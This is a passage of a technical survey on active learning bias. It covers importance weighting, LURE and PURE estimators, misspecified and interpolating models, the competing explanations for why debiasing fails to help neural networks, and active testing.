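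Suppose the labels follow a distribution $p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)$ that the model can represent, and that the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. (Least squares amounts to this when the noise is normal with constant variance.) At any single input $x$, the expected loss of another parameter $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta}(Y \mid x)\right] = d_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right) \ge 0 .$$

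The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. So $\theta^*$ is the best parameter at each input, and therefore for any mixture of inputs, including one that an active learner has chosen. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) derives the result this way and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira (2000), who studied training and test inputs with different distributions.

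The argument also covers a learner that uses past data to choose inputs. Given the past data, the label at a newly chosen input still comes from $p_{\theta^*}$, so the gradient of its loss at $\theta^*$ has mean zero. The sum of these gradients is therefore a martingale, like the sum of the errors in IWAL. This requires selection to depend only on inputs and past data. Annotators who skip ambiguous recordings break this condition, because the labels they supply no longer follow $p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)$. The chosen inputs must also vary enough to determine the parameters, since labels at the input 1 alone cannot determine the slope of a line. Under these and some technical conditions, unweighted maximum likelihood is consistent.

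Training with weights is consistent here too, but the fitted model usually varies more than it would without weights. Suppose the true relation is a line and the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every input. For a large number of labels $n$, the fitted line's expected squared error on the population exceeds that of the true line by about $c\,\sigma^2/n$, where the constant $c$ depends on the selection and the weights.

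| Selection probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 | $c$ without weights | $c$ with weights |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 2.85 | 3.64 |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 1.74 | 2.35 |

A learner that favours the inputs 0 and 2 chooses well, because points far apart determine the slope of a line better than points close together. Without weights, it needs 13% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy, but it needs 17% more when weights are used, because they shrink the influence of the items at 0 and 2 and enlarge that of the few items in the middle.

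### Models that are too simple

A misspecified model is one that does not contain the true relation, like the line fitted to squares. Bach (2006), in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, worked out where such fits end up for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. If a learner draws inputs from a distribution $q$ and gives them weights $w(x)$, the fit converges to

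$$\theta_{q,w} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[w(x)\,\mathcal{L}(y, f_\theta(x))\right].$$

This is generally not the parameter with the lowest population risk, and collecting more labels does not correct the difference. Bach shows that the two parameters coincide if the model is well specified or if the weights are importance weights, $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution of inputs in the population.

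Comparing the weighted and unweighted fits can therefore reveal that the model is misspecified. If the line were the right model, the two slopes would approach the same value as labels accumulate. In the example, the weighted slope approaches 2 and the unweighted slope approaches 1.63.

The lecture slides *Active Learning for Regression* similarly state that, in linear regression with importance weights, the average fit approaches the best fit the model allows, even if the model is misspecified. The remaining gap is very small if the model is approximately right. The method in the slides, from a 2006 paper by Sugiyama, can therefore choose inputs mainly to keep the variance low.

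Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that weighting is also necessary for misspecified non-parametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data. They also cite 2016 experiments in which several versions of the weighted loss consistently underestimated the expected error, so the theoretical guarantee does not ensure accurate estimates of that error in practice.

#### A group that the learner never looks at

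Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which selection and misspecification together lead to a permanently worse classifier. The items lie along a line in four groups, and the learner has to choose a threshold and classify everything to its right as positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of items | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
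| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

No threshold classifies every item correctly. The best one lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies only the left half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%. But a small initial random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, which puts the first threshold near the middle, in group 3. A learner that always queries the item closest to its threshold then queries only group 3. Its threshold settles at the middle of that group and misclassifies all of group 2, for an error of 5%. The learner never corrects this mistake because it classifies group 2 as negative with high confidence and so never queries it.

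Importance weights alone cannot correct this, because group 2 has no chance of selection. Random exploration alone is also insufficient. Suppose the learner draws a tenth of its labelled items uniformly and the rest from close to its threshold. Group 2 then makes up only 0.5% of the labelled set. The threshold in group 3 misclassifies only those items, while the better threshold misclassifies about 45% of the labelled set, so unweighted training keeps the worse threshold. Adding importance weights returns the error rates to 5% for the threshold in group 3 and 2.5% for the better one, so the learner can find the better threshold.

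Dasgupta and Hsu solve the problem differently, with a learner that groups the unlabelled items into a tree of clusters and draws random items within each cluster. It estimates the overall error by weighting each cluster's estimated error by the cluster's known share of the data. The learner can therefore label fewer items from clusters that turn out to be nearly pure, while still counting those clusters in proportion to their size.

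#### When the bias is small compared with the noise

Even when the model is misspecified, weights can make the fitted line less accurate if there are few labels. In the example with squares, the unweighted, tilted line has an extra squared error of about 0.15 that does not shrink as labels are added. If the labels have noise with a standard deviation of 5, the constants in the table imply that weights increase the error from noise by about $(3.64 - 2.85) \times 25/n$, or roughly $20/n$. The unweighted line is therefore more accurate until the learner has about 130 labels. With less noise, the weighted line becomes more accurate after fewer labels.

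Bach's algorithm makes this choice from the data. It estimates the risk of a fit as its importance-weighted loss on the labelled items plus a correction for overfitting. It then searches for the best compromise between the current weights and the full importance weights. Because the full importance weights are always among the candidates, the result remains consistent.

He tested it on artificial data drawn from Gaussian mixtures in two dimensions, with up to 100 labels and ten repetitions. Three common selection rules, including choosing the most uncertain item, did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong model. His full algorithm did better than random sampling. A version that chose each new item assuming it would get a weight of 1 also beat a version that assumed importance weights. This comparison is not fully direct, because both versions then searched for the best compromise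 between their weights and the importance weights. His proof for learners that adapt to earlier labels covers only well-specified models, although he was working on an extension.

### Models that fit every example

Unlike the line, an interpolating model is flexible enough to fit every training example. It does not have to give up accuracy on one example to gain it on another, so changing the weights may have no effect. With squared error, for instance, a model that fits every example exactly has zero weighted loss for any set of positive weights.

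Classification is less simple, because the usual logistic loss never reaches zero. Consider a negative item at $-1$, a positive item at $+1$, and a model with score $ax + b$ that predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. An item's margin $m$ is its score, with the sign reversed for negative items, so a larger margin means a more confident correct prediction. For large margins the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$. If the positive item has a weight of 256, the total loss is about

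$$256\,e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)} .$$

For a given steepness $a$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 256 \approx 2.77$, which puts the boundary at $x = -2.77/a$. When $a = 5$, the weight moves the boundary away from the positive item, to $-0.55$. But training can always reduce the loss by making the scores steeper. At $a = 10$ the boundary is at $-0.28$, and as $a$ grows it approaches zero, where it would be without weights. Multiplying a loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5, which matters less as margins grow.

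In this model the effect of the weights fades slowly. The gradient shrinks like $e^{-a}$, so going from $a=5$ to $a=10$ takes roughly 150 times as many gradient steps as reaching $a=5$. A practitioner who stops training early will still see the effect of the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, started from a general version of this argument. Soudry and colleagues had proved that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually finds the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest items. That boundary depends on the items' positions, not their weights. Byrd and Lipton asked whether real neural networks behave the same way.

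#### The experiments with weighted networks

Their main experiment trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and repeated each run with nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Flipping 5% of the training labels in each class did not change this result.

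They also checked whether networks trained with different weights agreed on individual images. For each of the 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over the nine runs. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on a test image, while single runs that differed only in their starting point agreed 78% of the time. This comparison probably understates the effect of the weights. A majority vote removes much of the randomness from the starting point, so votes should agree more often than single runs if the weights have no effect.

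The finding held for other networks and data, but the training times were long. When the language model BERT was adapted to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while practitioners typically stop after three or four. In a test with all ten classes of images, weights at first improved accuracy on a shifted mix of classes, but the benefit faded. Some of those networks needed up to 200 epochs to settle, whereas an earlier study that found weights useful had used 10.

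An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect, as expected from the two-item model, where a penalty stops $a$ from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not preserve the effect. Weights also kept some influence in residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, but not after Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. They could not explain why. They object that under an L2 penalty a weight's effect depends on the penalty's strength, and nobody knows which strength gives the correct amount of weighting.

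When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the network assigned more test images to the other class. This effect lasted, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. So an active learner's choice of items can greatly affect an interpolating model even if the weights on those items do not.

The three-input example shows an extreme case. If the learner labels ten items, selecting the three inputs with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, there is a 35% chance that it never sees the input 2. Many quadratics then pass through the other two points, and weighting those points does not help to choose one of these quadratics. With uniform selection, the chance of missing the input 2 is under 2%.

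These experiments used one weight per class, whereas in active learning two items of the same class can have very different weights. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about active learning with networks, which the next section examines.

#### Theory after Byrd and Lipton

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading effect formally in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. They analysed both training and generalisation, and included weights that are learned along with the model's parameters. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) also covers weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss.) If the weights settle at positive values and a linear classifier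 can separate the data, gradient descent still drives the weighted loss to zero, and so every item's loss goes to zero whatever its weight.

The argument about margins depends on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. If the loss for large margins is $1/m$ instead, the two-item total becomes $256/(a+b) + 1/(a-b)$, and the best $b$ is $\tfrac{15}{17}a$. The boundary is then at $-0.88$ for every $a$, so the weight keeps its full effect however long training lasts. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) analyses weighted gradient descent for linear classifiers. The answer to its title question therefore depends on the loss function. A loss that preserves the effect of weights also preserves the damage from badly chosen ones, such as a huge weight on an item that the proposal rarely selects.

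### When unweighted selection beats unbiased weighting

A learner that does not need an unbiased loss can choose items purely to train a good model. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, compare such schemes with unbiased ones. Their learner has a pool of $N$ items and a surrogate, an existing model that predicts the labels better than chance. In a single step, the learner selects each item independently with a probability that depends on the item's input and the surrogate's prediction. It then obtains the labels of the selected items and trains on them, with or without weights.

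For a model with one parameter and a large pool, the expected squared error of the fitted parameter is about

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[S^2\,g(x)\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[S\,h(x)\right]\right)^2}.$$

Here $S$ is an item's weight if the learner selects it and 0 otherwise. At input $x$, $g(x)$ is the average squared gradient of the loss, and $h(x)$ is the average curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. In an unbiased scheme, $S$ averages 1 at every input, so selection cannot change the denominator. Without weights, a learner can make the denominator larger for the same number of labels by picking items with high curvature.

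For a line through the origin with constant noise, the curvature at an input is proportional to $x^2$, so the best unweighted scheme labels the inputs furthest from zero. If inputs are spread evenly on both sides of zero and the learner labels a tenth of them, the best unbiased scheme has 25% less excess error than random selection, and the best unweighted scheme has 63% less. The unweighted scheme's advantage can be much larger when extreme inputs are rare. Kolossov and colleagues give a distribution for which the best unbiased scheme has more than 30 times the error of the best unweighted scheme when the labelled share is very small, and they prove that this ratio has no upper limit.

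Their Theorem 4 shows that such cases are common. Under conditions that typically hold for maximum likelihood with a correct model, some biased scheme beats every unbiased one whenever the labelled share of the pool is small enough. The proof slightly changes the importance weights of the best unbiased scheme, so it does not show that dropping weights altogether is always better.

#### What the unweighted scheme gives up

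The low-dimensional theory, in which the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grows, assumes that the parameters that best fit the selected items also best fit the population. This holds if the model contains the true relation. If the model does not contain it, Kolossov and colleagues note that the error will generally stop shrinking even as the learner gets more data.

Fitting a line to the inputs 0, 1 and 2 shows the risk. When the true relation is a line, the best unbiased scheme has a constant $c$ of 1.92, while an unweighted learner that labels only the inputs 0 and 2 has 1.67. But if the labels are the squares of the inputs, the unweighted learner fits $y = 2x$, which matches both of its labels but has a population error of 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the best line. This error can't be detected from its labels because it never labels the input 1.

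The best unweighted scheme usually selects every item whose score is above a threshold and no others. Labels chosen by this or any other top-score rule cannot give an unbiased estimate of the population risk, so that estimate requires a separate random sample.

Kolossov and colleagues also obtain a formula for linear regression that allows misspecification. It assumes normally distributed inputs, labels that depend on a single direction in the input space, and a surrogate that knows this direction. With $\delta > 1$ labels per parameter and no regularisation, the excess squared error of the unweighted fit is

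$$\left(\beta_{\text{all}} - \beta_{\text{selected}}\right)^2 + \frac{V_{\text{selected}}}{\delta - 1}.$$

The two values of $\beta$ are the best-fitting slopes along the direction that matters, one for the whole population and one for the selected part. $V_{\text{selected}}$ is the variance of the labels around the second slope. The first term is the error due to a biased selection and does not shrink with more labels. With 2 labels per parameter, the second term equals $V_{\text{selected}}$, so a selection that lowers this variance can make up for some bias. With 101 labels per parameter, the second term is only a hundredth of $V_{\text{selected}}$, and the same bias may add far more error than the lower variance removes.

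#### Which items to prefer, and when fewer are better

According to the theory, it is better to select hard items, whose labels are uncertain under the surrogate, when there are many labels per parameter, and easy items in some settings where there are few. Taking only the hardest items can fail badly even where a milder preference for hard items helps.

We should also be somewhat sceptical of the surrogate's confidence. Suppose that each kind of input has a separate probability to learn, and that a surrogate estimates 0.02 for one kind and 0.40 for another. If these estimates were exact, the second kind should get 3.5 times as many labels as the first. If each could be wrong by 0.05, Kolossov and colleagues recommend planning for the most uncertain probabilities within that margin, 0.07 and 0.45, which reduces the ratio to about 2. In some cases, a less accurate surrogate led to better selection.

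They tested their schemes on a binary image classification problem with logistic regression, using 34,345 images that a separate network had converted into lists of 2,048 numbers. Biased selection often gave a lower test error than unbiased selection. With a good scheme, training on 40% of the labels gave a test error close to that of training on the whole pool, and some selected subsets did better than the whole pool. This also happened with a surrogate trained on only 1,472 other images, so the improvement did not require a surrogate trained on a large amount of labelled data.

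A model can do better with fewer labels when some labels are much noisier than others. Suppose we estimate an average from a pool of $N$ measurements, where 90% have a noise variance of 1 and the other 10% have a noise variance of 21. The plain average of all $N$ measurements has a variance of $3/N$. Discarding the noisy ones reduces it to $1.11/N$, provided that both groups have the same true average. Theorem 2 of Kolossov and colleagues generalises this. Here, it implies that discarding a few measurements helps if their noise variance is more than twice the pool's average. Weights inversely proportional to the noise variance do slightly better still, at $1.105/N$, but they are not importance weights, because they reflect how reliable a label is and not how likely the learner was to select it.

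## Why did correcting the bias fail to improve neural networks?

A neural network can usually fit every label it trains on, and importance weights affect such a network less the longer it trains. But real training stops at some point, so the weights could still help. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same actively chosen labels with three objectives (the naive estimate, PURE and LURE) and measured each trained model's loss on fresh data. When the model was a straight line, the weights lowered this loss. With neural networks, they made little difference or raised it slightly.

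### A line fitted to a curve

The linear test used a pool of 101 points with one input each. Five points lie near $-1$, and the other 96 lie in two clusters, one between 0 and 0.5 and one between 1 and 1.5. The outputs follow

$$y = \max(0, x)\left(|x|^{3/2} + \frac{\sin(20x)}{4}\right),$$

a rising curve with a ripple, which no straight line can match. The proposal was a softmax over each point's squared distance from the points already labelled, so it favoured the five outlying points. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the selection 1,000 times, with between 10 and 100 labels, and tested the fitted lines on 10,100 points from the same distribution.

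The weighted lines came close to the lowest possible test loss after a few labels, and the unweighted lines did worse. The same was true with an epsilon-greedy proposal. A rough calculation shows how much selection can matter on this data. The best line for the whole distribution has a slope of 1.30 and a mean squared error of about 0.20. If each of the three clusters supplied a third of the labels, the unweighted line would have a slope of 0.78 and an error of about 0.32.

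The weights helped even though, for a fixed line, they made the loss estimates noisier.

### The neural networks

The main network was Bayesian, meaning it had a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. It had two convolutional layers and about 80,000 parameters. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on the unbalanced, partly mislabelled digits described earlier, starting with 10 random images. They then added one image at a time, using a softmax with $T = 10{,}000$ over a score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). An image has a high BALD score if plausible parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions for it.

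After every three new labels, a separate network was trained with each of the three objectives. The network that scored the images always used the naive estimate, so all three were trained on the same labels. Differences in selection therefore cannot explain the results.

Training with LURE or PURE slightly raised the test loss and lowered the accuracy by slightly more. Farquhar and colleagues plot these differences but do not tabulate them, and they describe the unweighted networks as only marginally better. The standard errors over 45 runs are small enough to tell the curves apart, but single runs varied a lot.

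| Change to the experiment | Result of training with weights |
|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) instead of digits | Slightly worse |
| Equal numbers of each digit | Slightly worse |
| Monte Carlo dropout network | About the same |
| One hidden layer of 50 units | Broadly as in the main test, with more scatter |
| $T$ between 1,000 and 20,000 | Broadly as in the main test |
| LURE also used to train the scoring network | Almost identical to the main test |

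Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian network with little computation by switching off random units at prediction time and averaging the results. In his thesis, Farquhar reports that weights hurt the main type of network, called a radial network, much more than the dropout network. On the digits, the radial network was slightly better than the dropout network without weights but noticeably worse with them. On FashionMNIST, it stayed ahead either way. Farquhar concludes that success at active learning is not a reliable test of how well a network approximates Bayesian inference.

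The dropout result may have a simpler cause than a difference in how the two networks learn. Farquhar and colleagues found that the dropout network's BALD scores fell within a narrow range. A softmax over nearly equal scores is nearly uniform, so LURE's weights are close to 1 and the correction would have had little effect.

Two other settings matter for interpreting the results. Each network trained for up to 100 epochs, and each epoch contained 1,000 copies of the labelled set, so a network could see every labelled image up to 100,000 times. That leaves plenty of time for the effect of weights to fade. But Farquhar and colleagues also held back 1,000 labelled images to decide when to stop, which could end training while the weights still had some influence. (A practitioner with a small labelling budget would not have 1,000 spare labels, and might see more overfitting.)

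### Could two biases cancel?

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the result to active learning bias and overfitting bias having opposite signs. If the two are similar in size, they partly cancel, so removing only the active learning bias leaves the overfitting bias uncorrected.

Overfitting bias is measured as a trained model's loss on a test set minus its LURE-weighted loss on the training items, while active learning bias is measured on a fixed model with fresh test items.

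| Relative size of the biases | Expected effect of removing active learning bias |
|---|---|
| Active learning bias much larger | Training improves. This is most likely for simple models. |
| Overfitting bias much larger | Almost nothing changes, because the model overfits either way. |
| Similar sizes, opposite signs | Training may get worse. |

The measurements partly fit the explanation that active learning bias can offset overfitting bias. Weights helped in linear regression, where overfitting bias was small compared with active learning bias. They worsened the neural network's results on digits, where the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign. (One network run had an overfitting bias about 100 times as large as the rest, which caused a spike in the averaged curve.) Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe unweighted active learning as an ad hoc form of regularisation,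 meaning a change to training that discourages overfitting.

The FashionMNIST results fit this explanation less well. Overfitting bias was much larger than active learning bias there, so the weights should have made no difference. But the weighted networks did slightly worse on test data than the unweighted ones, even though their measured overfitting bias was smaller.

The comparison between the sizes of the two biases is also unreliable, because the active learning bias was measured on a network trained on 1,000 images and the overfitting bias on networks trained on small, actively chosen sets. A network trained with few labels makes more and larger errors, so its active learning bias could be quite different from that of the 1,000-image network.

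A more basic problem is that the explanation concerns the value of the estimated loss, while training uses the estimate only to compare parameters. Adding 0.44 to every model's estimated loss makes the estimates more biased but does not change which model has the lowest one. Selection could counteract overfitting only if the upward bias were larger for parameters that overfit than for those that don't, which Farquhar and colleagues did not measure.

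The pool of ten items shows why the two errors may not simply add up. Active selection made the naive estimate too high by 0.44 on average, and memorising the two hard labels made the training loss too low by 0.26. If these errors added up, the training loss of the model that memorised the labels would be $0.26 + 0.44 - 0.26 = 0.44$. It is actually 0, with or without weights, because the upward bias came from the losses on the hard items, and memorising their labels removed those losses.

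This doesn't refute the looser idea that hard items act as a regulariser. A network that doesn't fully memorise its labels still has some loss on them, and emphasising hard items might push it towards better parameters. Farquhar's thesis is more cautious here than the original paper, presenting the cancellation as a hypothesis that makes a counterintuitive result plausible.

### Rules of thumb

Farquhar and colleagues recommend always using LURE instead of PURE, and give five rules for choosing between LURE and the naive estimate:

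1. LURE does relatively better the closer the proposal is to the ideal one, which samples items in proportion to their losses.
2. LURE is more likely to help if little overfitting is expected.
3. LURE tends to have a larger effect on highly unbalanced datasets, because the naive estimate gives rare items that were actively selected too much influence.
4. LURE matters less if the training data does not represent the test data, because that mismatch will probably be larger than the active learning bias.
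5. LURE costs little when evaluating a finished model and will usually help.

The first rule is derived from the variance of the estimated loss, so it is a better guide to evaluation than to training, where a different proposal is best. The third rule predicts that the effect will be larger, but not that it will be beneficial. On the digits, the weights were slightly harmful with both the unbalanced and the balanced data.

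Following the fifth rule does not require weights in training. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* cites a 2021 analysis by Kirsch, Farquhar and Gal in which random versions of score-based selection rules never did worse than always taking the top score. A practitioner can therefore select items with a softmax, record the probabilities, and train without weights. They can still use weights to evaluate the trained model if they apply the same kind of selection to a separate test set.

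### Networks that overfit less

The second rule depends on the cancellation explanation, which can be tested. If weights fail to help neural networks because of overfitting, they should help a network that overfits less. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*.

A depth uncertainty network is a Bayesian neural network in which the number of layers is uncertain. It makes a prediction after each layer and averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its depth, which depends on how well that depth fits the data. Shallow networks represent simpler functions, so a learner with few labels should rely on them and move to deeper ones as it gets more labels. The companion study, *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning*, confirmed that the inferred depth grew with the amount of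 data.

Murray and colleagues used networks with ten hidden layers on nine regression datasets with 308 to 45,730 items each. The learner began with labels for 20 or 50 randomly chosen items and usually added 20 at a time, drawn from a softmax over BALD scores with $T = 10$. They ran each experiment 40 times, or 30 times on the largest dataset.

LURE removed the active learning bias when Murray and colleagues used it to evaluate fixed networks, but training with it left the test loss essentially unchanged. They had expected an improvement, and they present this as a surprising negative result and as evidence against the cancellation explanation.

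The strength of this evidence depends on which bias was larger, and their paper contradicts itself on this. It first states that overfitting bias was larger than active learning bias in depth uncertainty networks for the datasets shown, but not in dropout networks. Later, when discussing training, it states that active learning bias was much larger, "at least for certain datasets". The result is a problem for the cancellation explanation only if the second statement is right, because under the first the explanation predicts little or no change, which is what they found.

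The first statement probably contains a mistake. If we replace "larger" with "smaller", it means that depth uncertainty networks have more active learning bias than overfitting bias and dropout networks do not. This would agree with the later statement, the paper's introduction, and its finding that dropout networks overfit more. But the text gives no numbers for either bias that would confirm this reading.

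There are other reasons for caution:

- Murray and colleagues write that they measured active learning bias with a network trained on 1,000 randomly selected items. The three datasets in their main comparison contain 506, 768 and 1,030 items, of which 80% were for training, so none had more than 824 training items. The description cannot be right for those three, and the size of the bias depends on how well the network was trained.
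- The companion study found that depth uncertainty networks tended to overfit less only on datasets where they also outperformed dropout networks. By root mean squared error, they did so on five of the nine regression datasets. On the other four, the experiment may not have tested a network that overfits less.
- The main text describes a preference for shallow networks, but the list of settings gives every depth the same initial probability. This probably matters little, since the companion study found almost no difference between equal and decreasing probabilities.

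### The variance explanation

Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how the error of a trained model breaks down. The prediction $\hat{f}(x)$ depends on which items the learner selected and on the random starting point of training. If $f(x)$ is the true average output at $x$, the expected squared error of the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\right)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{f}(x)] - f(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat{f}(x)].$$

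They argue that what Farquhar and colleagues call overfitting bias is part of the variance term, because an overfitted model changes a lot from one training set to the next. Neither the bias term nor the variance term can be negative, so bias from selection cannot cancel overfitting. They suggest that LURE reduces the trained network's bias but increases its variance by a similar amount. A line has only two parameters, which a few labels determine well, so the weights barely increase its variance and the reduction in bias lowers its overall error.

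The equation does rule out cancellation in a literal sense. It does not rule out regularisation, which usually works by accepting some bias in return for a larger fall in variance. A prediction with no bias and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 4, while one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an expected squared error of 3. (The equation applies to squared error. Both studies used negative log-likelihood as their main test loss, which does not generally split up in the same simple way.)

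Both explanations allow the unweighted network to do better because its predictions vary less, but they differ on why the predictions vary less. Under the regularisation explanation, emphasis on hard items restrains the network, and weights remove that emphasis. Under the variance explanation, uneven weights make training depend too heavily on a few items.

On the digits, Farquhar and colleagues found that LURE had the lowest variance of the three estimators, so they were surprised that the naive estimate produced the better model. This result doesn't rule out the variance explanation, because they measured the variance of the estimated loss of one fixed network, which is different from how much trained networks vary. Weights can increase the variation between trained models enough to make a good selection of points worse than a random one, as happened with the line fitted to the inputs 0,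 1 and 2.

Added variance could explain the failure even if the weights reduced no bias in the networks. If a network can represent the true relation, its parameters have no bias for weights to correct, so weights usually just add variance, as they do for simpler models. This would explain a null result when the weights are fairly even and slight harm when they are not. It also agrees with van Tulder and Loog's finding for streams, where setting every weight to 1 improved results in quite a few cases.

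#### The difference in temperature

Murray and colleagues also point out that the two studies used very different values of $T$. Their own value was 10, and they mistakenly say that Farquhar and colleagues used 10,000 for linear regression. The published settings give 10,000 for the digit network and 1, with normalised scores, for the linear regression. So the weights helped when $T$ was 1, had no effect at 10, and did slight harm at 10,000.

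This order fits the variance explanation, because a higher $T$ makes selection less even, and so the weights too. But the scores in the three experiments are on different scales, so the values of $T$ are not directly comparable. A score difference of 0.0005 at $T = 10{,}000$ has the same effect as a difference of 0.5 at $T = 10$. BALD scores for ten classes cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, while regression scores have no such limit. Murray and colleagues could therefore have had quite uneven weights even at $T = 10$ if their scores were widely spread.

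Farquhar and colleagues worry that a high temperature $T$ interferes with the requirement that every item have a chance of selection. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the practical danger is an occasional enormous weight. They did see more variance in the estimated risk at higher temperatures.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A higher $T$ increases both the emphasis on hard items and the unevenness of the weights, so changing $T$ alone would not show which explanation is right. A more useful test would start from uniformly selected labels, which have no active learning bias, and add one effect at a time. The table shows the results expected under each explanation, including the one from the previous section that weights lose their effect as a flexible network trains.

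| Experiment | Emphasis on hard items regularises | Uneven weights add variance | Weights fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform selection, with random weights as uneven as LURE's | Little change | Worse | No lasting change |
| Uniform selection, with extra weight on hard items | Better | Worse or unchanged | No lasting change |
| Active selection with LURE, trained for much longer | Harm persists | Harm persists | Harm disappears |

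The first experiment is probably the most informative. Random weights that average 1 leave the loss estimate unbiased and are unrelated to how hard an item is, so any lasting harm would have to come from variation in the weights. The experiment also takes little compute because it doesn't require scoring the pool between labels.

One could also measure both terms of the error equation by training many networks with each objective and comparing their predictions on the same test items. If the variance explanation is right, LURE networks should agree less with one another, but their average prediction should be no worse. The 40 runs by Murray and colleagues are not ideal for this, because each used a different split into training and test items. Each test set held a tenth of the data, so a given item was a test item in only about four runs.

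Neither study ran these experiments, so both explanations remain hypotheses. The variance explanation looks somewhat stronger. It accounts for the slight harm on FashionMNIST, where the cancellation explanation predicts no change, and it doesn't require two errors in a loss estimate to cancel inside the trained parameters. Fading weights may have kept all the effects small, but that alone cannot explain why weighted networks did slightly worse.

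### A different kind of debiasing

Later work claims gains from debiasing deep active learning, but not always through importance weights. In *Debiased Active Learning with Variational Gradient Rectifier*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the same observation that a preference for hard items biases learning. They then use variational methods, which approximate probability distributions, to measure bias in the network's internal representations of the data. Two regularisers that draw on the history of training alternately adjust the gradients, one to encourage consistent uncertainty and the other to limit fluctuations. They report that the method counteracts bias in most of the active learning scenarios they tried.

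LURE weights the losses to get an unbiased estimate of the population risk, whereas Chen and colleagues try to train a better network by acting on its gradients during training. Regularisers can improve a network whether or not its labels were actively chosen, so a gain from their method does not show that active learning bias in the loss was harming the network. Their regularisers could still help test the second rule of thumb. If they reduce overfitting and the cancellation explanation is right, adding LURE's weights should help more than it did for the networks of Farquhar and colleagues.

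## How well does the correction work for evaluating a fixed model?

A fixed model's parameters don't depend on the test labels, so there is no overfitting bias for the active learning bias to offset. The evaluator can also meet every condition for LURE to be unbiased. The weights can't lose their effect as they do in training, because evaluation doesn't involve minimising the weighted loss.

The model is no longer chosen independently of the labels if developers test ten versions on the same labels and keep the one with the lowest estimated error. They will tend to keep a version whose estimate is too low by luck, as IWAL's learner does. They then need new labels to get an unbiased estimate for that version.

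### Active testing step by step

Choosing which test items to label so as to estimate a fixed model's risk with few labels is called active testing. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, argue that anyone who has to choose training labels carefully cannot afford a large random test set either. Their procedure uses LURE together with a surrogate, a second model that gives a probability for each possible label:

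1. Train the surrogate, usually on the data that trained the evaluated model.
2. For each unlabelled item in the test pool, average the evaluated model's loss over the surrogate's probabilities for the label. This is the item's predicted loss.
3. Draw one item with probability proportional to its predicted loss, after raising very small probabilities to a minimum. Record the probability.
4. Obtain the label and compute the actual loss.
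5. Retrain the surrogate on the new label if there is enough computing power, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Average the actual losses with LURE's weights.

Like any poor proposal, one based on a bad surrogate makes the estimate vary more but does not bias it.

For squared error, the predicted loss of item $n$ is

$$\left(f(x_n) - \mu_n\right)^2 + \sigma_n^2,$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrogate's prediction. If the evaluated model predicts 20 degrees and the surrogate predicts 23, with a standard deviation of 2, the item's score is $9 + 4 = 13$. An item on which the two agree, with a standard deviation of 1, has a score of 1.

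The second term includes noise that no amount of data could remove. Most active learning methods are designed to avoid this noise, because a model learns little from items whose labels are nearly random. But those items add a lot to the average loss, so a tester needs to sample them. Kossen and colleagues found that BALD, which leaves out such noise, worked less well for testing than a simple measure of total uncertainty.

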